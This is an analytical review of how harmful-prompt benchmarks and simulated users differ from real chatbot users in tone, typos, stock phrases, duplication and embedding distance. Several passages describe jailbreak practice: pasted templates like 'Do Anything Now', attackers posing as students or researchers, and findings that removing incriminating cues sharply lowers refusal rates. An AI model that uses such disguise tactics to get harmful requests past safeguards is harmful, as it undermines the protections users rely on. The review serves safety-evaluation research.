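The difference in tone varies between models. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* sorted sentences by real and simulated users by emotion, then compared the two sets using total variation distance, the share of labels that would have to change for them to match. The distance from real users was 18.8% for the generic GPT-4o-mini and 2.1% for the informed GPT-5.2. For feedback to the chatbot, GPT-5.2's distance was much larger, at 27.3%. Simulated users generally praised the chatbot far more than real users did.

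Simulated users also volunteered more about themselves, including invented relationships, past events and plans. A real user who wants a birthday message for a colleague might type "bday msg for coworker, keep it short". A simulated user is more likely to mention that the colleague has been a great support since they joined the team.

Constructed harmful prompts can also overexplain because some benchmarks, including *HarmBench* and *SORRY-Bench*, required a clear unsafe intention. "Write a doctor's note for Monday" would probably not qualify, but adding "so I can pretend I was ill" makes the intention clear. Real users have good reason to leave out such a motive. How often they do is unknown, and some probably explain themselves, especially if they think their reason is a good one.

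### Users who are supposed to be in distress

A person in distress may write in fragments, repeat themselves or lose their train of thought. Researchers often use simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people in distress, and when they check whether the simulated messages are realistic, they tend to focus on content.

For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated messages for distress and for beliefs disconnected from reality. The rating form had no question about spelling or coherence, so a message that expressed severe distress in perfectly punctuated paragraphs could still pass.

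In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine clinicians who knew about treating substance use disorders rated simulated patients above the neutral midpoint for realism, and one said a patient seemed like a real person. But their most common criticism was artificial language, such as a patient using the phrase "functional reward".

Simulated patients are also too alike in their symptoms. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, and their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. Questionnaire answers don't show whether the models' writing is equally uniform.

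*VicSim* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2025) has the best figures on errors. It presents a simulator for training campus safety dispatchers and uses 5,427 real text messages reporting incidents, from 2018 and 2019. Under 6% of the human messages were free of errors, compared with over 88% of the model-written ones.

That gap is very large, but the most common error in the human messages was missing punctuation at the end, which many people always leave out of text messages and few would call a mistake. The reports include both noise complaints and more frightening incidents, and their writers were addressing human dispatchers, not a chatbot. Li and colleagues removed names and places to protect privacy and had a language model fill in replacements, so even the real messages contain a little generated text.

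### Typos may only show that a person was typing

Crowdworkers type their attacks by hand, often quickly, so they make typos too. Researchers also make typos, and the *PromptSet* team found some in their own prompts and in academic papers they had reviewed. A high error rate could therefore distinguish people from language models without distinguishing real users from people paid to imitate them.

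Typos may not reliably show that a person wrote a prompt. *Templated or fully synthetic?* listed them among the signs of human writing, but warned its annotators that they can be artificial. The misspelled version of *SORRY-Bench*, for example, is full of artificial typos. A real user with autocorrect may also send a harmful request with no typos.

General estimates of real users' errors aren't much help either. David and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typos or grammatical errors, more than three times the rate that *PromptSet* estimated for typos in programmers' prompts. The two estimates cover different writers and different kinds of error, and neither separates harmful messages from the rest. ToxicChat labels harmful messages, but a low error rate there might only reflect the cleaning that Lin and colleagues did first.

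A fair comparison would use the same checker on harmful messages from WildChat, the crowdworkers' attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, and model-written prompts. It would exclude pasted text and code, report errors per 100 words, and have people verify a sample of the flagged errors, as in *PromptSet*. Comparing matched pairs on the same subject would also help. If crowdworkers and real users had similar error rates, typos would indicate little more than that a person typed the message.

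## Which phrases and sentence patterns keep recurring?

Constructed prompts can also repeat whole phrases and requests. AdvBench repeatedly uses the same few expressions about wrongdoing, and many of its prompts are near-copies of each other. HarmBench has far fewer near-copies. Real users repeat text too, often by pasting jailbreaks that other people wrote.

### Stock phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench

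In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) combined the 520 instructions in the released version of AdvBench with HarmBench's 200 standard requests. They made word clouds of the 40 most frequent single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences.

Many of the recurring phrases are *triggering cues*, words or phrases that make harmful intent obvious. Golchin and Wetter divide them into inherent cues, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft", which sound bad in any setting, and contextual cues, which sound bad only because of the request around them. For example, "step-by-step instructions" is harmless in a question about building a bookshelf but is a contextual cue in a request for a forged medical certificate.

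Counting single words would miss some of these cues, such as "without getting caught", which is one of the most frequent three-word sequences even though each of its words is neutral. Other cues are phrases built around a single word, such as "steal", which appears in phrases about stealing sensitive, confidential or personal information.

Word clouds rank phrases but don't show what share of prompts contain each phrase. AdvBench supplies 72% of the combined prompts, so the clouds mostly describe AdvBench. There is no comparable word cloud for real users' harmful messages, so the analysis can't show how much more often the benchmarks use these phrases.

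The word clouds also understate repetition, because Golchin and Wetter removed common instruction words before counting, including "write", "create", "generate", "develop", "give" and "provide". The appendix to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* lists 15 example instructions from AdvBench, and 12 start with one of those six verbs. Two of the 15 ask for step-by-step instructions and two ask for a tutorial. The examples are illustrations rather than a random sample, but they show how repetitive the phrasing can be.

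Golchin and Wetter also found that models refused far less often when the triggering cues were gone, which suggests that the wording causes many of the refusals.

### How many prompts are near-copies?

Golchin and Wetter looked for near-copies by turning each prompt into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair within a dataset. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise.

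The comparison sets were random samples of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each sample was the same size as the benchmark, because a larger set gives every item more chances to match another. A set of 520 prompts contains 134,940 pairs, compared with 19,900 in a set of 200.

| Set | Items | Duplicated at 0.85 | Duplicated at 0.95 | Left after merging duplicates at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
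| AdvBench | 520 | About 89% | Over 45% | 207 |
| Maths problems | 520 | About 6% | Not given | Not given |
| HarmBench | 200 | 16% | 0% | 200 |
| Maths problems | 200 | 3.5% | Not given | Not given |

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. Even at 0.99, where only almost exact copies count as duplicates, over 11% of AdvBench prompts are duplicated.

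The share of HarmBench prompts counted as duplicates falls from 16% at a threshold of 0.85 to zero at 0.90, the threshold Golchin and Wetter chose when selecting prompts to test models. Their data therefore support a strong criticism of AdvBench but a much weaker one of HarmBench.

The duplicated share is also larger than the share a researcher could delete. If ten prompts form five matching pairs, all ten count as duplicated, but the set still contains five different requests. This is partly why merging AdvBench's duplicates at 0.90 leaves 207 prompts, or 40% of the original set.

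Other measures of similarity give different results. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, splits texts into eight-character pieces and divides the number of pieces two texts share by the total number of different pieces in the pair. The invented requests "Write a fake doctor's note for Monday" and "Write a fake doctor's note for Tuesday" score about 0.6, so they would match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. In FUSE's set of 200 harm-related questions, 38 were redundant at 0.8. All 38 came from one of the set's four sources, so part of a set can be very repetitive even when the overall rate is low.

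The maths problems may be a less lenient baseline than Golchin and Wetter think. They consider it lenient because nobody expects maths problems to be as varied as real attacks, but each problem usually has its own story, while a typical benchmark request is one sentence about an offence. Short sentences on related subjects tend to have similar embeddings even if nobody copied anything. Short, harmless requests on a narrow subject would be a fairer baseline, and real users' harmful messages would be better still.

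The repetition in AdvBench is easy to see without embeddings. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the benchmark's 520 prompts ask for instructions for making a bomb.

### Where do the templates come from?

AdvBench's repetition probably comes largely from few-shot generation, in which a model is given a few examples and writes more like them. The model tends to copy the examples' form as well as their subject. Each round used five of the same 50 seed instructions, so each seed appeared in about a tenth of the rounds and could influence about 50 of the finished prompts. As far as the published description goes, the model also wasn't shown what it had written in earlier rounds, so it could easily write much the same request again.

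Another method is to work through a list of categories. Shen and colleagues took 13 scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy and asked GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each that the policy would not let it answer, changing only the scenario's name and description in the request. This spreads the questions evenly across subjects, but the questions start from what is forbidden rather than from what somebody might need. Souly and colleagues criticise one question that asks whether the writer has cancer based on "these symptoms" but lists none. A real user would probably have described them.

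Prompts built from lists of jailbreak tactics vary more. WildJailbreak's prompts draw on thousands of tactics, so two prompts will rarely use the same combination. But each tactic is only a short description, which a model may word in much the same way every time. Saglam and Kalogerias note that the dataset's harmless look-alikes came from the same framework, so a stock opening there is not necessarily a sign of harm.

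Crowdworkers reuse attacks that are quick to write or have worked before, such as the fill-in-the-blank attacks that Ganguli and colleagues found. The roughly 50 most active workers in that study wrote an average of about 620 attacks each, more than most people could write without repeating themselves.

Benchmarks also reuse each other's prompts. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18% of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Golchin and Wetter found 25 AdvBench prompts among the 313 in Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT benchmark. Both benchmarks screened out repeated requests within their own sets, but a model's scores on them are not fully independent of its score on AdvBench.

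Sentence patterns can recur even when the words change. "Write a fake note" and "Draft a misleading letter" share only the word "a", but both consist of a verb, an article, an adjective and a noun. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) looks for this kind of repetition by labelling each word with its part of speech and finding recurring sequences of four to eight labels.

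Language models seem prone to repeating sentence patterns even without a template. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) had models regenerate human-written texts and found that the new versions varied less in sentence structure and had fewer unusually complex sentences. The paper deals with ordinary text, so the size of the effect in harmful prompts is unknown.

### Do real attackers avoid these phrases?

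Golchin and Wetter argue that the benchmarks are unrealistic because real attackers hide their intentions, design their requests carefully and write messages unlike everyday ones. They add that even attackers with minimal skill rarely use self-incriminating language.

They base this on earlier research about security and machine learning, not on logs of what attackers typed. One of the three works they cite on hidden intentions is a study by Ganguli and colleagues, in which the attackers were paid crowdworkers. Part of the evidence about real attackers therefore comes from constructed prompts.

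Google's reports on how hackers and state-backed groups use AI give the claim some support. According to Google's summary of a November analysis (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025), some of these groups posed as students or researchers to get information that its chatbot would otherwise withhold.

Other attackers put in less effort and tried well-known jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reported that Google had earlier seen a "handful" of these cases, including attempts to get basic instructions for creating malware. One state-backed attacker copied public jailbreak prompts into the chatbot. These anecdotes about a small group of serious attackers don't show how often either approach occurs.

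Ordinary users can be very direct. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that users often sent adversarial and explicit prompts early on. Many of these users were probably testing the models. A message can be explicit without sounding like AdvBench, since someone who bluntly asks for sexual content has no reason to mention getting caught.

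The question is hard to settle from logs. Automatic tools miss many disguised requests, so a sample of flagged messages will make real users look more direct than they are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public collection of real adversarial messages and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks.

The claim is plausible for skilled attackers, who have good reason to avoid words that might lead to a refusal, but less convincing for everyone else.

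### Real users copy jailbreaks from each other

Real users also use templates. A shared jailbreak is often a long, fixed text with a gap at the end for the user's request. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found 76 different jailbreaks of this kind in archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks.

Reusable jailbreaks also have stock phrases. Many popular jailbreaks end by checking that the chatbot has understood its instructions. Piet and colleagues searched for a few such phrases in Shen and colleagues' collection and found 318 likely reusable jailbreaks, 223 of which they confirmed by hand.

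Shen and colleagues measured how widely people shared such texts. They compared all 1,405 jailbreaks in their collection using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked any two texts with a similarity above 0.5, then used an algorithm to group the linked texts into 131 families.

| | Small families (fewer than nine jailbreaks) | Large families |
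|---|---|---|
| Share of families | 91% | 9% |
| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts sharing them | 2 | 24 |
| Average time in circulation | 42 days | 208 days |

Most jailbreaks disappeared quickly, but a few spread across several sites for months and changed as they spread. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days.

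That collection shows what people shared, but not how often anyone used it. WildChat has better evidence of use. Zhao and colleagues counted how many times each of the seven most common jailbreaks appeared in the log and how many users sent it. The average ranged from about four copies per user for one jailbreak to more than 18 for another.

The best-known jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", had the most users (531) but the lowest success rate. An automatic detector flagged only 16% of the replies to it, compared with 38–71% for the other six. People evidently kept pasting it even though it usually failed.

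Real attacks can be extremely repetitive, which weakens the argument that duplication makes a benchmark unrealistic. But users who copy a jailbreak repeat the text around the request and can insert any request they like, while AdvBench often repeats the request itself. A log of user messages may therefore contain thousands of near-copies and still cover a wide range of requests.

Some datasets combine real templates with constructed requests. JailbreaksOverTime has about 3,900 jailbreaks, most of which originally had a gap for a request. Piet and colleagues filled each gap with a different harmful request, taken from existing safety datasets and questions GPT-4 had written for Shen and colleagues. They also used votes on JailbreakChat to simulate which jailbreaks people would have chosen each day. Many of the dataset's harmful prompts are therefore combinations that no user is known to have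 sent, although Piet and colleagues describe the dataset in their abstract as "real user interactions".

### What repetition costs

Repetition makes a test less informative than its size suggests. If a model refuses one request for a fake doctor's note, it will probably refuse a near-identical request too, so the second answer adds little. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

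Here n is the number of prompts and m is the average number in each cluster of similar prompts. The correlation ρ measures how alike a model's results are within a cluster. Every prompt counts fully if ρ is zero, and each cluster counts as a single prompt if ρ is one.

With clusters of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so a benchmark of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 274 independent ones. If a model complied with 20% of the prompts, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 3.4 percentage points to 4.7.

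Kaur chose these values for illustration and did not measure them in AdvBench. Merging AdvBench's near-copies at 0.90 gives 207 groups averaging 2.5 prompts each. If the groups were equal in size, a correlation of 0.1 would leave an effective sample of about 450. Reducing that to 274 would require a correlation of about 0.6, which is possible for prompts that are almost the same.

*FUSE* uses a simpler correction, counting its 200 questions as 162 after removing the redundant ones. An error range that treats all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √(200 ÷ 162), or 1.11.

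Even a very small correlation between attacks by the same person can matter when each person wrote hundreds of them. The most active crowdworkers wrote roughly 31,000 attacks, about 620 each. If the results of attacks by the same worker had a correlation of just 0.01, those 31,000 attacks would provide only as much information as about 4,300 independent ones. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether these workers had distorted the study's main results and found no significant effect.

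Reusing prompts in different combinations can also make a test look larger than it is. Shen and colleagues tested models with 107,250 samples, but these covered only 390 different questions, each asked five times with each of 55 jailbreaks. This is still a sensible way to compare jailbreaks.

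## How far apart are the sources in embedding space?

Embeddings let researchers compare two whole collections of prompts at once, rather than comparing single features such as length, spelling or stock phrases. Each prompt becomes a point, and researchers measure how far apart the two sets of points are. By this measure, AdvBench and HarmBench differ clearly from ordinary chatbot traffic, but nobody appears to have measured their distance from real users' harmful messages.

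These distances are harder to interpret than a count of typos because each one combines differences in subject and style, and even two samples from the same source almost never have a distance of exactly zero.

### Measuring the distance between two collections

Mean cosine similarity is the simplest measure. It pairs every prompt in collection X with every prompt in collection Y and averages the similarities:

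S(X, Y) = (1 / nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here n and m are the numbers of prompts in the two collections. S(X, X) measures how similar the prompts in one collection are to each other on average, excluding each prompt's comparison with itself. A few close matches hardly affect this average, though they do affect Golchin and Wetter's count of near-copies. For example, pairs among the 24 bomb-making requests make up only 276 of the 134,940 pairs in AdvBench, so they can add at most about 0.002 to the average.

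A low S(X, Y) doesn't necessarily mean that two collections differ. If both cover hundreds of subjects, most pairs will have little in common, whichever collection the prompts come from. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) allows for this by also counting the similarity within each collection:

MMD²(X, Y) = K(X, X) + K(Y, Y) − 2K(X, Y)

K is an average similarity, like S, but researchers can choose how to score each pair. A common choice is exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by σ. If the average score is 0.5 within one collection, 0.3 within the other and 0.2 across the two, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If all three averages are 0.3, MMD² is 0.

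*Sliced Wasserstein distance* measures how far the points in one collection would have to move to match the other. This is easy on a line. To compare the points 1, 2 and 6 with 2, 4 and 9, pair them in order and average the gaps of 1, 2 and 3, which gives 2. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the method projects all the points onto a random line, calculates the distance there, and repeats this for many lines:

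SW(X, Y) = (1 / L) × Σₗ W(θₗ · X, θₗ · Y)

L is the number of lines, θₗ is the direction of each one, and W is the distance along it.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares how two collections are spread across groups. A clustering program first sorts all the prompts into groups of similar ones, without knowing which collection each came from. P and Q are the shares of each collection in each cluster, and M is the average of the two:

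JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

Suppose there are two clusters, one of blunt requests and one of requests with some background. Real prompts split 70% to 30% between them, and constructed prompts split 30% to 70%. P is then (0.7, 0.3), Q is (0.3, 0.7), and their average M is (0.5, 0.5).

KL(P ‖ M) = 0.7 × log₂(1.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.6) ≈ 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.119

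KL(Q ‖ M) is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is about 0.12 bits. Identical shares would give 0, and collections with no cluster in common would give 1. Some researchers use natural logarithms instead, which makes the divergence 0.08 and the maximum 0.693.

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to build a score that compares model-written text with human text. They wanted it to detect both when a model writes things that people hardly ever write and when it never writes things that people do. Constructed prompts could fail in both ways, for example by repeating "without getting caught" and never including a pasted document.

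The MAUVE score replaces the even average M with a range of mixtures, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, from almost all Q to almost all P. Each mixture gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c × KL(Q ‖ R)) and exp(−c × KL(P ‖ R)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under that curve. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical and a score near 0 means they are very different, the reverse of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

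### AdvBench and HarmBench compared with ordinary traffic

After removing duplicates, Kaur compared constructed harmful prompts, 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, with ordinary traffic in the form of 9,089 randomly chosen opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Kaur represented each prompt using TF-IDF, which counts words and two-word phrases and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. Kaur also represented each prompt as a 384-number embedding from a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The two methods gave nearly the same mean similarities.

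| Comparison | TF-IDF | Language-model embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between the benchmarks and real messages | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| Within the real messages | Not given | Not given |

Benchmark prompts are therefore 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real messages. The agreement between the two methods suggests that the result isn't specific to one embedding model, but it doesn't show how the prompts differ from real messages.

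Much of the distance probably comes from subject matter. The benchmarks are almost entirely about crime, abuse and other harm, while people on LMSYS-Chat-1M asked about everything from code to poetry. Prompts in any collection on a single theme would resemble each other and differ from general traffic. A thousand cooking questions from real users would probably show the same pattern.

The missing bottom row of the table matters because the low similarity between benchmark prompts and real messages may mostly reflect how varied the real messages are. This would be the case if two random real messages also had an average similarity of about 0.05, since a benchmark prompt would then be as similar to a typical real message as real messages are to each other. The benchmarks would still be unusually concentrated on one theme.

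Kaur also calculated MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance over 500 random lines. Both take the spread within each collection into account, and Kaur reports that they confirm the separation. The sliced Wasserstein distances from the benchmarks to real traffic range from 0.014 to 0.020. A distance of 0.02 would be substantial, because an embedding of length 1 in 384 dimensions typically extends only about 0.05 along a random line.

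The distances between AdvBench and HarmBench are just as large, at 0.014 to 0.022. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks don't help locate real traffic between them, and instead sample from a "narrow, partially redundant region" of possible attacks. That description is hard to reconcile with the distances. If the benchmarks are as far from each other as from a general collection of chatbot messages, they can't both be in one narrow region by the same measure.

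Sample size may be part of the explanation. Small samples differ more by chance, and both benchmarks are small, so chance inflates the distance between them more than their distance from the 9,089 real messages. HarmBench's contextual requests, which include background passages, could also set it apart from AdvBench. Two constructed sets can be this far apart, so a distance of this size doesn't distinguish real prompts from constructed ones.

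The more important limit is that the real messages were ordinary. Kaur writes that the result shows only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. A benchmark could be far from everyday use but close to real attacks, as its designers want. Testing that would require a large public collection of real adversarial messages, and Kaur knows of none.

Kaur adds an argument that doesn't depend on any distance. If a model gives no harmful replies to a benchmark but would give them to a kind of request that is rare in the benchmark and common among users, its perfect score puts no upper limit on how often it causes harm in use. Any conclusion about users drawn from the benchmark therefore depends on an assumption about how the two sets of prompts are related. The measured gap is a reason to doubt that assumption, although most of the ordinary messages used to measure it were probably never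 going to lead to harm.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) held the subject fixed when they compared real users with 24 user simulators. The tasks were coding and writing, so the results are about everyday requests, not harmful ones.

Each task used 5,000 English WildChat conversations. As in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, each simulator received a summary of what a real user had wanted and nearly the same reminder about typos and lazy typing. It also had instructions to spread information over several turns. The assistant in the new conversations was the open model Qwen3.5-122B.

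Mehri and colleagues did not embed the conversations directly for their main results. A language model first described the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings:

- what the user requested and how fully they specified it
- how they responded to the assistant
- what background they gave
- their communication style, including tone, length and formatting
- the function of each message, such as giving information or asking for an action (in a scheme called DAMSL)
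- a second set of labels for each message, such as "inform", "thank" or "goodbye" (in a scheme called SGD)

The researchers instructed the model to leave task-specific words out of the first five, so "asks for a Python function" might become "requests an artifact". They then embedded the combined descriptions, sorted the real and simulated ones together into 500 clusters, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions across those clusters.

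The divergence between real users is a good baseline. It was measured by matching each of the 5,000 conversations with another WildChat conversation that had a similar goal but a different user. This controls for the subject in roughly the same way as the simulations do.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
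| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

GPT-5.4's divergence was about nine times the baseline for coding and 24 times for writing. The two simulators trained to imitate people were among the closest to real users on at least one task, but their divergence was also far above the baseline. A simple classifier given the same embeddings identified simulated users with over 90% accuracy in every case.

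The figures are apparently in natural-log units, because the highest ones in the paper are just below 0.693 (ln 2). On that scale, the difference between a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split in the two-cluster example comes to 0.08. Even the best general models differed from real users by about three times that much.

Bigger models were not reliably more realistic. Llama 3.1 8B came closer to real users than Llama 3.3 70B on both tasks. The simulators also resembled each other, with 30% of all pairs less than 0.10 apart. Mixing conversations from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the divergence slightly, to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing, but mixing two models that behaved alike did not help. A set written by several models may therefore cover more of what users do than one written by a single model.

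The gap also depended on the kind of behaviour. Mehri and colleagues clustered each kind of description separately and got these results for GPT-5.4 on coding tasks.

| Behaviour | Real users compared with each other | GPT-5.4 compared with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.163 |
| Background given | 0.029 | 0.222 |
| Responses to the assistant | 0.032 | 0.302 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.417 |
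| Function of each message (DAMSL) | 0.026 | 0.429 |
| Labels for each message (SGD) | 0.321 | 0.627 |

GPT-5.4 imitated the kinds of requests real users make much better than the way they phrase them. If the same is true of harmful prompts, a model could choose plausible requests and still phrase them unrealistically, but nobody has run this test on harmful requests.

A divergence can be misleading without its baseline. The last row has the highest score in the table, 0.627, but real users were already 0.321 apart on that measure. GPT-5.4 did far worse relative to its baseline on communication style.

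To see which behaviours caused the gap, the researchers looked for terms typical of clusters dominated by real or simulated users. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding tasks, messages in the real users' clusters were terse, commanding and purely transactional, while those in the simulator's clusters were friendly, thankful and enthusiastic.

Some other terms suggest that the experiment's design contributed to the gap. Several of the simulators' typical terms include the word "termination", and the simulators had to send a special signal when they finished. Real users' typical terms include "did respond" and "evaluation occurred", which probably come from descriptions of people who did not respond again. Many real users may have left after one message, while the simulators had instructions to spread their requests over several. The real users were also talking to older OpenAI models, whose replies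 could have affected what they wrote next. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this last problem.

### What gets embedded matters

Mehri and colleagues repeated the analysis with embeddings of the whole conversation and of the user's messages alone. With these embeddings, the simulators looked much closer to real users, particularly on coding tasks.

| Simulator and task | Whole conversation | User's messages | Descriptions of behaviour |
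|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coding | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.248 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coding | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.4, writing | 0.282 | 0.249 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing | 0.335 | 0.296 | 0.615 |

The simulators' goals came from the same conversations their messages were compared with, so the messages were about the same things. For example, if a real user types "regex for uk postcodes" and a simulator with the same goal writes "Hi! Could you help me create a pattern that checks UK postcodes? Thanks so much!", embeddings of the two messages will probably be close together, because both are about checking postcodes. But descriptions of their style might be "terse command, no greeting" and "polite question, greets and thanks the assistant", which have little in common.

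The choice of text can reverse a ranking. Llama 3.3 70B appears closer to real users than GPT-5.4 does with whole conversations from coding tasks, but its divergence is almost twice GPT-5.4's with descriptions of behaviour.

Mehri and colleagues conclude that the low scores for raw text come from shared words and subjects and are weak evidence about behaviour. This explanation is convincing for coding but less so for writing, where raw text also showed large gaps. They also report no baseline of real users for raw text, so it's unclear how low a score of 0.054 is.

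As a rough baseline, two samples of n conversations from the same source, grouped into k clusters of similar size, should diverge by about (k − 1) / 4n in natural-log units by chance alone. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations per sample, that is about 0.025. The raw-text score for GPT-5.4 on coding is roughly twice that, so the simulator was detectably different even on the measure most favorable to it. The baseline also suggests that most of the 0.028 and 0.020 divergence between real users was due to chance.

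A larger divergence isn't necessarily more accurate, because descriptions written in a fixed format can magnify small habits. If a simulator ends every conversation with "thanks", the describing model may record "expresses gratitude" every time, which could help push all of its conversations into separate clusters. To check that the clusters made sense to people, the researchers showed 15 annotators sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This confirms that the clusters group similar behaviour, but it doesn't show how much a divergence of 0.25 would affect a chatbot.

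In both studies, the distance between embeddings of raw text seems to depend largely on subject. Kaur's benchmarks differed in subject from real messages and looked far from them, while the simulators' messages shared their subjects with real users' messages and looked close. A comparison of real and constructed harmful prompts could therefore overstate the difference in style if their subjects differ, or understate it if their subjects match.

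Removing the original wording can also make a gap look smaller. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) compared real German counselling e-mails with two constructed sets. In one, two experienced counsellors invented both sides of 50 conversations. In the other, 34 counsellors exchanged e-mails with 13 trained students who played clients. Because people wrote all the e-mails, the comparison is a rare measurement of how realistically people write when they imitate someone with a problem. The content was not harmful, but the students were in a similar position to crowdworkers who write requests they don't need answered.

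The researchers compared individual messages using MAUVE on the raw text.

| Comparison | MAUVE (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the real conversations | 0.940 |
| Real and expert-written | 0.654 |
| Real and role-played | 0.195 |

The role-played e-mails were much less realistic by this measure than the ones that experts invented. The students' role-played messages averaged 139 words and real clients' messages 345, but length doesn't explain the result. When Steigerwald and colleagues resampled the real messages to match the role-played ones in length, the score changed only from 0.195 to 0.196. They attribute the distance to the style of the role-play and to the short case descriptions that several pairs shared, so the score doesn't separate subject from style.

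The gap almost disappeared when they replaced the text with labels. A program labelled each passage with one of nine counselling strategies or seven emotions. For each kind of label, the divergence between the real conversations and both constructed sets combined was only about 0.004 bits, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 bits between two halves of the real data. Such broad labels leave out nearly everything about how someone writes, while the detailed descriptions that Mehri and colleagues used keep a lot of it. The embedded text has to retain the feature that a researcher wants to compare. For example, descriptions that only mention a "casual tone" would be of little use for studying slang.

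### A distance needs a baseline

A distance between real and constructed prompts means little until it is compared with the distance between two sets of real prompts. For MAUVE, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, recommends first comparing two separate samples of real data, then comparing real with synthetic data using samples of the same size, and repeating both comparisons with different random samples. Kumar and colleagues did a similar check when they tested how separable their training and evaluation prompts were, and two halves of the training data scored about 0.50, the same as guessing.

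Sample size can change the conclusion. Steigerwald and colleagues first split their 124 real conversations in half and compared the halves. The divergence in counselling strategies between the real and constructed sets, 0.0035, was larger than 96% of the differences between halves, so it was only just outside the normal range. When they instead drew samples from the real data as large as the sets they were comparing, chance differences became smaller, and 0.0035 was well above their 95th percentile of 0.0020.

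The problem is worse for safety benchmarks because they are small. By the formula above, two random samples of 400 prompts from the same source, sorted into 500 clusters, would be about 0.3 apart by chance, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and real users on coding tasks. With 20 clusters, chance would account for only about 0.01. Someone who applied the 500-cluster method to HarmBench without a baseline could easily report a large gap that didn't exist.

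The measured distance also depends on the embedding model. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a study of private text generation, found that weaker models, including the one Kaur used, can inflate MAUVE scores and make synthetic text look more realistic than it is. By default, that model also ignores everything after the first 256 tokens, which would include most of a long pasted document. Mehri and colleagues tried three embedding models and found that the simulators' rankings stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, though distances can change even when rankings don't.

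Splitting one log into random halves is the easiest baseline, but it makes real users look more uniform than they are. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared real users with other real users, using samples of 1,000 opening messages from different parts of WildChat.

| WildChat messages compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
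| Random samples | 0.96 |
| Groups that differed in when they joined or how often they used the chatbot | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 |
| Different cities or states | 0.05 |

The score for different locations is surprisingly low, given that real people wrote both sets of messages on the same website. Language may be part of the reason, because one of Seegmiller and Preum's examples from Paris is in French, although they meant to keep only English prompts. A few heavy users could also dominate the messages from one city, especially since the researchers found that frequent users often sent variations of the same template.

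Even with those explanations, the results show that prompts can differ greatly from this sample of real users' messages without being unrealistic. Steigerwald and colleagues found a similar gap within their real counselling e-mails. The shorter half and the longer half had a MAUVE score of only 0.060, lower than the score for role-played e-mails. MAUVE scores from studies with different settings aren't comparable.

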